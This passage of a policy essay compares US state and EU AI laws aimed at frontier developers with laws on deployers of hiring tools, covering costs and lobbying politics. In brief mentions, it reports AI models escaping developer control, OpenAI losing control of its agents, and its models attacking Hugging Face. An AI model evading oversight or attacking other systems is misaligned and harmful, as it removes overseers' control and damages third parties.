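The last part of the argument is that regulating a few rich companies spares everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Caputo (2025) explains that this approach depends on how companies make progress. As long as better models require ever more computing for the initial training run, regulators can see who is buying it and place the burden on the big companies best able to bear it. If progress comes from other methods, a smaller company might build a dangerous model without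 regulators noticing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies according to their spending. Their sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending is harder to disguise than the computing used for one model, and it changes more slowly. But the rule would work only while dangerous models are expensive to build, because a company that found a cheap way to build one would not be covered.

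A good argument for regulating developers does not quite justify the present laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. If only the developer can prevent a catastrophe, it seems odd to let the developer decide how hard to try.

### The case for binding deployers

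A typing test may be a fair way to choose transcribers but not night watchmen, because it would needlessly exclude people with certain disabilities from that second job. The vendor sells the same test to both employers, and only the employer knows what the job involves, so civil-rights and consumer groups want the employer to be responsible for the decision.

The groups want to go further. In 2023, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published a model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations before and after an organisation starts using a system. It would bind developers as well as deployers. EPIC criticised Colorado's rewrite for dropping the testing requirements.

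They have good reason to include the vendor, because it can often find a bias that its customers can't. Take the small shop that selected 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, a gap that could easily be luck. Suppose 200 such shops use the same tool for the same job, with the same result in each. Together they selected 2,000 of 4,000 men and 1,400 of 4,000 women:

z = (0.50 − 0.35) ÷ √(0.425 × 0.575 × (1/4,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 0.15 ÷ 0.011 ≈ 13.6

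Every shop could test its own results carefully and find nothing conclusive, while the vendor could use the combined data to rule out chance as the cause of the gap. A law that puts the whole duty to test on deployers would therefore miss this bias, and so would Colorado's new act, which requires no one to test.

The second argument for deployer duties is that the deployer is the only company the applicant deals with. She knows that the retailer rejected her but may never learn the vendor's name, so the retailer is the obvious company to ask. Consumer Reports surveyed about 2,000 American adults in 2024 and found that 83% would want to know what information an AI hiring system had used about them, and 91% would want a chance to correct it.

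Ball and Ramakrishnan object that deployer laws make ordinary businesses answer technical questions that even experts sometimes can't answer. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses above a certain size that used AI in any decision that materially affected someone's access to work or services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Using a chatbot to draft the job description could also have triggered the requirement. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect companies to respond by leaving every decision about AI to senior management, which would discourage staff from trying new uses.

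Ball's February 2025 essay, *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, opposes the same family of bills. His criticism of HB 1709's breadth is fair, but a legislature can fix that by writing a narrower bill. Colorado's new act excludes advertising and most drafting, and requires the vendor to supply the technical answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that impact assessments could be reasonable for a bank or insurer that uses AI to decide loans or claims, and their proposal excludes such narrow systems. Their paper therefore gives weak support for leaving the Denver retailer alone.

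Supporters of deployer duties also say that anti-discrimination law is little use to people who don't know a machine was involved. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), written around 2019, describes an American Civil Liberties Union complaint about job advertisements that employers had shown only to men on Facebook. The lawyers had trouble finding plaintiffs because women who never saw the advertisements didn't know they had missed anything. Katyal adds that companies often own their algorithms as trade secrets, which makes them hard to examine even after someone sues.

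A vendor's tool can repeat the same mistake at hundreds of employers, while a single manager's prejudice affects one employer's applicants. That difference is a reason to require notices about tools, even though a woman rejected by a prejudiced manager doesn't know the reason either and nobody proposes a special notice about managers. But a notice about the machine wouldn't show the Denver applicants that it favoured men, so the argument supports testing better than it supports the notices that Colorado kept.

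Katyal recommends impact statements, codes of conduct and protection for whistleblowers inside companies. The frontier laws protect whistleblowers but Colorado's act doesn't, even though an employee of the hiring-tool vendor may be the only person who has seen the scores for both men and women.

### The case for neither

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies produce wonder, then fear and then bad laws. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and courts can apply old principles to new cases as they arise. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, large companies influence the rules they write, and agencies are slow to update them. He concludes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

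According to Pluribus News, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, has made a shorter version of the argument, saying that anti-discrimination laws already apply to AI and that new regulation could stifle innovation.

They are right that the old laws apply. Massachusetts used its consumer-protection law against Earnest over its lending model, and California is using its own against OpenAI. Dickinson's warning about guesswork also has support. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models based on their training compute. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Colorado repealed its first AI act before it even took effect.

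For discrimination, the weakness of this position is that general law waits for someone to complain. For catastrophes, it is that general law mostly acts after the harm, when the company responsible may be unable to pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a laboratory worth $2 billion could spend $100 million on a safeguard that reduces the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point:

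- expected saving to society: 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million
- expected saving to the laboratory, which can lose at most $2 billion: 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

To society, the safeguard is worth five times its cost, but the laboratory would lose $80 million by buying it. A company worth more than $50 billion would face the full $500 million, so it should buy the safeguard. Lawsuits alone may therefore give Google a tolerable incentive but give a small laboratory a poor one, yet SB 53 requires the least from developers with low revenue. Defenders of general law could reply that the state should require insurance, since an insurer would charge the small laboratory for its risk. But an insurance requirement would be a new special duty, and insurers have little data for setting premiums.

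Dickinson claims that special rules entrench large companies. Colorado's act is more likely to do this than the frontier laws, because it treats a landlord with two flats the same as a national bank. The frontier laws put their heaviest duties on companies that are already large.

Some special duties add more protection than others. New York City's audit law has achieved little so far. Lending discrimination was already illegal, however, when the Boston mortgage study was done, and the study still depended on a special duty to report applicants' race.

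### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 study of the draft EU AI Act, conducted for the European Commission by researchers led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. They took an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated how much each of the main requirements for "high-risk" systems would add to that cost, largely by pricing the staff time involved.

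| Requirement | Estimated yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Checking training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost, and opponents of AI laws have quoted that percentage ever since. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers objected that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that do none of these things already. A company that already does them would pay much less, but a small company without a quality management system might pay much more, since the study estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000.

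The Commission's own estimates were lower, and they separated the supplier's costs from its customers' costs. The Commission expected the supplier of an average high-risk system to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and perhaps €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Each organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A supplier with 200 customers would therefore pay at most €14,500 for that system, while its customers together would pay at least €1 million a year. This is a strong reason to assign one-time work, such as testing the tool, to the supplier and to require human oversight only where it is likely to help.

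California's privacy agency estimated in 2024 that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost about 52,000 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, or roughly $67,000 each on average. After the agency narrowed the rules in 2025, its estimate fell to about $1.2 billion. Both totals include the cybersecurity audits, so they overstate the cost of the rules on automated decisions, but the drop shows how much the cost depends on definitions.

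Estimates for frontier laws are scarcer. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, asked several AI models how many hours a company would need to comply with New York's RAISE bill. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. The method is crude, and the estimates were not based on experience of compliance. But even at $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

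If fifteen developers each needed 2,810 hours, they would spend about 42,000 hours in total. Colorado's deployers, assuming there are only 2,000, would reach the same total at 21 hours each. So a deployer law can easily create more total work than a frontier law, even when it requires much less of each company.

These estimates leave out the benefits, so they can show which company would do a task most cheaply but not whether the task is worth doing. The women in the Denver example lost about $150,000 in pay in a single hiring round, and testing the tool would have been worth the money even at several times the European figure if it had prevented that loss.

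### Who does what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on both developers and deployers. Suppose the Denver retailer has a sister company in Munich that uses the same vendor's tool, built on the same general-purpose model. The act gives duties to the model's developer, the vendor and the sister company, and requires them to pass information to each other.

| Company | Main duties | Information it must pass on |
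|---|---|---|
| Model company | Document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content | Capabilities and limitations to the vendor; a fuller technical file to regulators on request |
| Vendor | Manage risks, check the data for bias, design the tool for human oversight and assess it before sale | Instructions and known limitations to the retailer; serious incidents to the authorities |
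| Retailer | Follow the instructions, appoint a competent overseer, monitor the tool and keep its logs | Notice to staff and applicants; an explanation to a rejected applicant who asks; risks and incidents to the vendor and the authorities |

If its model poses "systemic risk", the model company must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

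These duties resemble the frontier laws at one end of the supply chain and Colorado's 2024 act at the other, but the EU act also requires companies along the chain to share information. SB 53 doesn't require a model company to tell a hiring-tool vendor anything beyond what it publishes. In Europe, the model company must give the vendor enough information to understand the model and meet the vendor's own obligations. If the Munich retailer notices that the tool puts women at risk of discrimination, it must also tell the vendor and stop using the tool.

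The model company's technical file for regulators has to describe its methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data. That information matters most for discrimination, but the act doesn't list it among the things the company must tell the vendor. The list does include the type and origin of the data and how the company cleaned it. The vendor has to check its own data for bias and may have to ask the model company how it checked the training data.

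A company can also change roles. If the retailer uses a general chatbot to rank CVs, it may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the vendor's duties. This is harsher than the likely result in Colorado, where the retailer would only be a deployer. It also avoids the problem that a chatbot's maker can't document a use it never intended.

The act requires less of private employers than its reputation suggests. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, but the Munich retailer doesn't have to.

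### Europe delays half the chain

The vendor's and retailer's duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July that year, according to National Law Review. It postponed the duties for systems used in fields such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028.

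The duties on model companies took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can now fine a model company that withholds the documents a hiring-tool vendor needs to meet its own requirements, although those requirements won't apply until sixteen months after the Commission gained that power.

The duties on vendors were delayed because they depend on detailed technical standards, and the standards bodies were running late. For model companies, the Commission already had a code of practice that a handful of firms could sign. Workable rules are quicker to write for a few companies that do similar things than for every employer, lender and school, so the delay doesn't show that European legislators thought catastrophes more urgent than discrimination. In the meantime, equality and data-protection law still protects job applicants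 in Munich, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to test the hiring tool.

Colorado has gone further and repealed its own version of these duties, which *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) describes as aligned with the EU act.

### Connecticut puts both in one bill

Connecticut passed its combined law after two earlier bills by Senator James Maroney failed. His 2024 bill required impact assessments from developers and deployers and became a model for Colorado's first act, according to Pluribus News. His 2025 bill began with a similar duty of reasonable care, but MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* reports that the version the Senate passed had no duties for developers and was a transparency bill for deployers. CT Mirror (2026) attributes the 2025 bill's failure to a veto threat from Lamont.

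Maroney told CT Mirror that for 2026 he wanted to regulate "more the use than the technology", but SB 5 also has a section on frontier developers. A committee report from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) explains that frontier models could help people who intend to cause catastrophic damage. The bill also included rules for employers, and legislators later weakened both parts. One Senate amendment changed the two together, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026).

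| Subject | Committee's version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's report proves a catastrophic danger | Large developer must act at once to eliminate it | Large developer must tell the employee what it has done |
| Model evades its developer's control | One of the listed routes to catastrophic risk | Not listed |
| Applicant rejected with an AI tool's help | Reasons, and a chance to correct data from third parties | Neither |
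| AI use with a discriminatory effect | Expressly banned | AI use is no defence to a discrimination claim |
| Bias testing in a discrimination case | Court must consider evidence of testing, or the lack of it | Court may consider evidence of testing |

The duty to eliminate a danger would have been remarkable because it set an outside standard of the kind that California avoided. SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, while this duty would have applied whatever the framework said. It would have covered only dangers that an employee had reported.

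Only the whistleblower protection remains in the frontier section. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that developers don't have to issue transparency reports or set up a way to report critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a thousandth of California's. The Connecticut General Assembly did give the attorney general the more useful power to seek a court order that stays in force while the company appeals.

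Leaving loss of control off the list has a strange result. The law covers employees whose job is to manage the risk that a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. But if one of them warns that a model has escaped its developer's control, the clause on catastrophic risk protects her only if she can connect the escape to something still on the list, such as a cyberattack.

Connecticut's employment rules still require a fairly detailed notice. Before the decision, an employer must name the tool and state its purpose, the categories of personal data it will analyse, the sources of that data and how the tool will assess it. This is more than Colorado's act requires before a decision, but applicants in Connecticut will know less than those in Colorado afterwards. MultiState's *Connecticut Scales Back AI Regulation in Third Legislative Push* describes an early draft that also gave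 people an explanation, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, all of which have since been removed.

The change to the testing clause could matter in court. Under the committee's version, an employer that had never tested its tool would have had to explain why. The enacted clause mentions only evidence that testing took place, so it helps employers that tested without clearly counting against those that didn't. A court could still draw its own conclusions from a lack of testing.

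The employer's supplier must provide the information the employer needs for its notices. The supplier can also agree by contract to send the notices itself, which would suit small employers and puts the work on the company that understands the tool. A supplier may withhold trade secrets if it says so. The attorney general can offer sixty days to fix a violation, for violations up to the end of 2027. The notices apply to tools that employers deploy from October 2027, so for notice violations this option will be available for three months.

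SB 5 shows that a legislature can regulate developers and deployers together without making one responsible for the other. Unlike the EU act, SB 5 doesn't connect the two. It doesn't require a frontier developer to tell a hiring-tool vendor anything, and employees' internal reports about catastrophic risk go to the developer's officers and directors. If the developer's engineers discover that their model marks down women's CVs, SB 5 gives the vendor no right to be told.

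## Who supports and opposes each kind of law

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a regulation depend on who bears its costs and who benefits. Members of a small group have good reason to organise when a cost or benefit falls on them, but hardly anyone organises when it is spread over millions of people. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book on the subject, lists the four combinations of concentrated and widespread costs and benefits.

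| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits are spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs are spread widely** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

"Entrepreneurial" refers to the politician or campaigner who has to rouse a public that wouldn't organise by itself.

### What the theory predicts

Suppose a frontier law prevents $340 million of expected harm a year and costs ten developers $5 million each. The benefit is nearly seven times the cost, but spread over about 340 million Americans it comes to a dollar each, and few people would write to a senator over that. Each developer has $5 million at stake and can easily afford a lobbyist. The people with most to gain can't organise because they don't yet know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a political science teaching text, gives the example of future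 victims of gun violence, and the same is true of people a future pathogen would kill.

A frontier law should therefore produce entrepreneurial politics, in which developers oppose the law and it passes only if a politician takes up the cause.

A deployer law, by contrast, spreads its costs across many businesses. If it costs 2,000 Colorado businesses $5,000 a year each, the total is $10 million, but none of them would hire a lobbyist over $5,000. The people who gain are mostly rejected applicants, who don't know one another. Under Wilson's test this is majoritarian politics, in which neither side is likely to organise much.

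That prediction is wrong. Employers already belong to chambers of commerce, and hospitals, landlords and farmers have their own associations. These groups exist for other reasons and can take on one more bill with little extra effort. Unions and civil-rights groups can do the same for workers and applicants. The teaching text avoids this mistake by focusing on whether each side is organised rather than on how costs and benefits are distributed. It makes this change because politics helps decide who bears the costs, so that distribution can't be treated as fixed in advance.

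With that correction, a deployer law should produce interest-group politics, with two organised sides, long bargaining and a compromise. It should also meet resistance in every legislative district, because every district has employers, whereas few have a frontier laboratory.

The 2025 bills fit the corrected version. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted a dozen AI safety bills in nine states and 33 broad consumer-protection bills similar to Colorado's. Two of the safety bills became law, in California and New York, but none of the consumer-protection bills gave another state a law like Colorado's. The numbers are small. Few people expected this result, and MultiState itself had predicted at the start of the year that the Colorado-style bills would be the ones to watch.

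### SB 1047 and its veto

In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener was the entrepreneur that Wilson's theory requires. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that his bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to submit safety plans to California's attorney general and to be able to switch off models they controlled. The bill's sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help shape a bill and campaign for it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

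None of these groups represents people who stood to gain more than anyone else. Wilson also had an explanation for groups like these. His former student Paul Quirk recalls in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) that Wilson paid unusual attention to people who enter politics because they care about a policy's general effects, and to organisations that recruit on that basis.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as the theory predicts. Anthropic didn't quite fit the theory, because after Wiener accepted some amendments, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier laboratory, supported the bill outright. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill passed the Assembly by 41 to 9, and that the Chamber of Commerce was among the organisations that asked for a veto.

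Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data". This second objection is an argument for regulating deployers. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

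The governor begins his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Since he mentions this first, he probably has their interests in mind, whatever he thinks of computing thresholds.

The bill's sponsors responded with a press release, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). If support was as broad as they claimed, the veto illustrates Wilson's point, because many people favoured the bill but few were likely to change their vote over it.

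### How SB 53 passed

Wiener returned in 2025 with a much lighter bill, SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the parts of SB 1047 he left out, including the shutdown switch, the duties that applied before training began and the yearly audits. He also replaced SB 1047's fines, which were up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, with a maximum of $1 million. For a model that cost $500 million to train, SB 1047's maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million.

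Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action again sponsored the bill, joined by the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the bill passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for it. Nobody voted against it until a committee meeting on 29 August. In September the Assembly passed it 59 to 7, and the Senate approved the final version 29 to 8.

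Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, a few days before the final votes. OpenAI didn't endorse it. In August it had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under Europe's code of practice. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. The strongest opposition came from business and technology associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, even though almost none of the chamber's members train frontier models or would have obligations under the act.

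This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Wilson's table. Associations whose member companies mostly didn't have to pay opposed the bill, while the companies that did were divided or quiet.

The size of the burden explains much of this. The major laboratories were already publishing safety frameworks, so SB 53 required little more of them. They may even gain from the law, because it requires their competitors to publish frameworks too. The associations were probably more worried about later laws, since a state that regulates a few AI companies could go on to regulate their customers.

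The laboratories and their allies defeated the bill that included audits and large fines, and a year later they accepted SB 53, which included neither, so its passage was not a defeat for them. The teaching text lists "tweaking the objective" among the usual tactics of organised groups, and the results of that tactic are easier to see in the contents of SB 53 than in the votes.

### New York and Illinois

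In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a much stronger version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. Future of Privacy Forum notes that that version prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its fines were also ten times those in the final act.

New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill as a condition of signing it. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul did this to bring the act close to California's law, and the changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky models and most of the fines. MultiState had predicted in October that Newsom's signing of the California law would make it politically easier for her to sign. It probably also gave her an existing text to use as a model.

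In Illinois, by contrast, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 with a yearly independent audit, the requirement California had dropped. The break-in at Hugging Face can't explain the tougher law, because it became public only after he signed. Location is likely part of the reason, since the leading laboratories aren't based in Illinois and a legislature finds it easier to impose burdens on companies whose offices and employees are elsewhere. It can't be the whole reason, because the laboratories aren't based in New York either, and Hochul still weakened her bill.

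Wilson's four types also leave out governors, who have done as much as any lobby to shape both kinds of law. Newsom, Hochul and Colorado's Jared Polis all wanted less regulation than their legislatures had passed, as did the governors of Virginia and Connecticut. A governor answers for the whole state's economy, and a company that has lost in both chambers needs to persuade only the governor. The teaching text allows for this by comparing interest groups to wind and tide acting on a boat whose crew has aims of its own.

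### The laboratories change their position

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not endorsed a year earlier. Anthropic was proposing that outside evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports.

Both concern about safety and self-interest could explain OpenAI's position. It had just lost control of its own agents, and its staff may have become more worried. It was also under investigation by the state, and a company in that position benefits from proposing rules before someone else writes them. Rules that apply to every laboratory also take away the advantage of a rival that spends less on safety.

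DeLong's review offers another explanation in a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens to Wilson's scheme when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. Before July 2026, an AI company could assume that a frontier law would impose costs on it and protect other people. Then OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which is also an AI company. A developer that could be attacked next has some interest in how carefully its competitors test their models.

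This change of position didn't extend to deployer laws. Bloomberg Government reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology group whose members include Amazon and OpenAI, was among those that urged Colorado to drop its audit requirements in 2026. A trade group doesn't speak for every member on every bill, but the two positions are commercially consistent. A frontier law applies to a handful of laboratories that can afford to comply, while an audit requirement for deployers applies to the laboratories' customers, some of whom might decide not to buy.

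### Colorado from 2024 to 2026

Colorado passed its first AI act in May 2024, before most of the businesses it covered knew about it. Its sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, later told CBS News that the act was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

Polis signed the act but said he had reservations about its effect on innovation and competition. In June 2024 he, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised in an open letter to revise it. The act was not due to start until February 2026, so its opponents had nearly two years to work against it. The teaching text lists delay as a standard tactic for opponents who are better organised than supporters, but in Colorado the legislature itself had written the delay into the act.

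Two organised sides then formed, much as the corrected theory predicts. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a coalition of labour, consumer, civil-rights, privacy and public-interest groups that wanted to keep the law. Business and technology groups opposed them.

Businesses wanted different things, however. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that large, cautious organisations may prefer detailed rules because they can show that they complied. A start-up may prefer a vague law and a small chance of being sued. Software vendors and their customers also had opposite interests in who should be liable when a tool discriminates, one of the points on which talks broke down in 2025.

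An attempt to amend the act failed in that year's regular session. Polis then called a special session for August, partly to try again, but legislators could agree only to postpone the act's start to 30 June 2026. After that, he convened a working group to find a compromise that would protect consumers at a lower cost to business.

Polis was not a neutral chairman. According to EPIC, he publicly supported congressional Republicans' proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have stopped Colorado from enforcing the act. Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium, including Weiser, a member of Polis's party who would have enforced the act. The governor's office also drafted the replacement, and the Future of Privacy Forum sees the office's influence in the wording, which drops many of the terms that Rodriguez had borrowed from privacy law.

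In May 2026 the replacement passed with what CBS News calls "broad bipartisan support". Business groups got rid of the duty of care and the controls that went with it, while consumer advocates kept human review and correction. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks pressure from consumer advocates may also explain why the new act has fewer exemptions and a broader definition of a decision. A lawsuit and pressure from the White House had weakened the bargaining position of anyone who wanted to keep the 2024 act. A legislator who liked that act could reasonably have voted for the replacement because the alternative was to lose in court.

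The compromise may last because Rodriguez, the main advocate of stronger rules, is retiring from the legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum considers his position as majority leader critical to passing the bill, and thinks further changes are unlikely without someone in a similar position. This is a general weakness of entrepreneurial politics, which relies on individual advocates who may leave office while interest groups like the Chamber of Commerce remain active.

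### Virginia and the question of party

Virginia came closest to joining Colorado. Its Democratic-controlled legislature narrowly passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. He argued that it would discourage new jobs and burden small firms in particular, and that discrimination and privacy laws already protected people.

Quirk criticises Wilson's types for leaving out what he thinks is the most important thing to know about any current policy dispute, which is whether it sets liberals against conservatives or divides both. The dispute in Virginia between a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor seems to be about more than party, since Polis in Colorado and Ned Lamont in Connecticut, both Democrats, made much the same objections as Virginia's governor.

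Democrats disagree among themselves about deployer laws, and most Republicans oppose them. Republicans object partly because the word "discrimination" connects these laws to older arguments about race and hiring. A law about biological weapons doesn't raise those arguments, which may be why SB 53 passed the California Senate in May 2025 with no votes against it. Republicans in Colorado also found their state's law easier to support after the state replaced its rules on discrimination with notices.

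### Two California bills, two weeks apart

California offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison because the same legislature passed both kinds of bill, SB 53 and SB 7, in September 2025. SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have regulated how employers use automated tools to hire, promote, discipline and dismiss people. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September and vetoed SB 7 on 13 October. A year later he signed SB 947, a narrower version of SB 7.

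| Bill | Assembly vote | Final Senate vote | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on frontier developers | 59–7 | 29–8 | Signed, 29 September 2025 |
| SB 7, on automated management | 45–17 | 28–9 | Vetoed, 13 October 2025 |
| SB 947, on dismissal and discipline | 53–14 | 28–10 | Signed, 30 September 2026 |

SB 53 and SB 7 had similar support in the Senate, but SB 53 had much more in the Assembly. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly regardless of how many members attend, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. SB 53 received 18 more votes than it needed, and SB 7 received four more. Democrats held 60 of the 80 seats, and LegiScan's *CA SB7* records 45 votes in favour, so at least 15 Democrats voted against the bill or did not vote. Many of them presumably had employers in their districts who disliked it.

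SB 7 failed, and so did a broader bill on automated decisions from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who presented SB 53 on the Assembly floor. Her bill stalled in the Senate that month.

HR Dive quotes Newsom's objection that SB 7 would impose "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought that forthcoming privacy rules would address some of the problem. His criticism of the notices has some merit, because a scheduling program doesn't need the same treatment as a program that dismisses people. But it is hard to reconcile with his 2024 veto of a frontier bill, which he faulted for not covering critical decisions about people. In 2025 he signed a frontier bill with the same omission and vetoed SB 7, which did cover those decisions.

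The governor's decisions look more consistent if he was judging how much each bill would cost and how many companies would complain. SB 1047 threatened the state's most valuable industry with large fines and SB 7 affected nearly every employer, while SB 53 did neither. Two messages can't prove this, and a governor may sincerely believe that a bill is both well meant and badly drafted.

The legislature did not override the veto of SB 7. An override would have required two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed the Senate with 28 votes, but its Assembly vote was nine short of two-thirds.

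### What survived in SB 947

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a new bill, SB 947, in February 2026. Its sponsor was the California Federation of Labor Unions, whose affiliates have 2.3 million members. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators, also lists the California Nurses Association and the campaign group TechEquity Action as supporters.

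A deployer law can provoke many kinds of organisation that have no obvious reason to lobby on how OpenAI tests a model. The Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to California's SB 947. The Senate's analysis, California Legislature's *SB 947*, also lists the California Apartment Association and the League of California Cities, since local governments are employers too. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records its opposition through a coalition. In *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026), the California Farm Bureau told farmers that the bill would bring new compliance duties and possible legal liability.

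McNerney got the bill through by making concessions. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the vetoed bill had covered independent contractors as well as employees, applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, and usually required notice before an employer used a tool. The new law covers only the dismissal and discipline of employees, and it requires notice after the tool is used. Workers could still sue under the bill when the Senate analysts wrote their analysis. The version that reached Newsom left enforcement to public officials, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

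Wilson's theory fits these cuts. They kept protection for existing employees, many of whom belong to the unions that sponsored the bill, and removed it for job applicants and contractors, whom unions mostly don't represent. No union would have spoken for the women in the Denver example either, because none of them worked for the retailer yet. The cuts may also have been the quickest way to meet Newsom's objections. That explanation is compatible with Wilson's, because the sponsor had most reason to defend the part that helped its own members when the governor wanted a smaller bill.

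Newsom signed SB 947 as part of a package of 13 AI bills, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027.

### Safety groups and civil-rights groups

The groups and legislators behind frontier laws and deployer laws partly overlap. Encode began in 2020 as a campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk scores. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, was then a teenager worried about racial bias. Encode later sponsored both of Wiener's bills. McNerney wrote the bills on automated management and also SB 813, which concerns outside bodies that assess AI risks.

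The two movements cooperate most easily in opposing federal attempts to override state law, which would threaten both kinds of statute. They also both tend to support whistleblower protections and outside audits, since neither trusts companies to report on themselves.

Civil-rights advocates and safety groups disagree about what to do first. Many civil-rights advocates think that talk of future catastrophes distracts from people whom software is already turning down for jobs and flats. Safety groups reply that a pathogen would kill people of every race, and that a state gets only one chance to prevent it. A legislature can address both subjects, as Connecticut did in one act. But legislators have limited time and goodwill, and a group that uses its influence to push for audits of AI laboratories has less left to push for rules on hiring tools.

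Supporters of the two kinds of law also want different remedies. Civil-rights groups usually want people to be able to sue, because they remember periods when the government didn't enforce the law. Safety groups see little use in a right to sue after a catastrophe and would rather have information beforehand, even if only officials can act on it. This makes safety groups easier for companies to bargain with, which helps explain how SB 53 passed with so few opponents.

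The alliance between safety groups and civil-rights groups could break if Congress offered strict rules for frontier developers in exchange for cancelling state AI laws. Some safety groups might be tempted, since one national standard would cover every American laboratory, but civil-rights groups would lose Colorado's act and get nothing in return. A bill that overrides only state frontier laws would avoid this conflict, and only the safety groups would have to decide whether the trade was good enough.

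### Money in the 2026 elections

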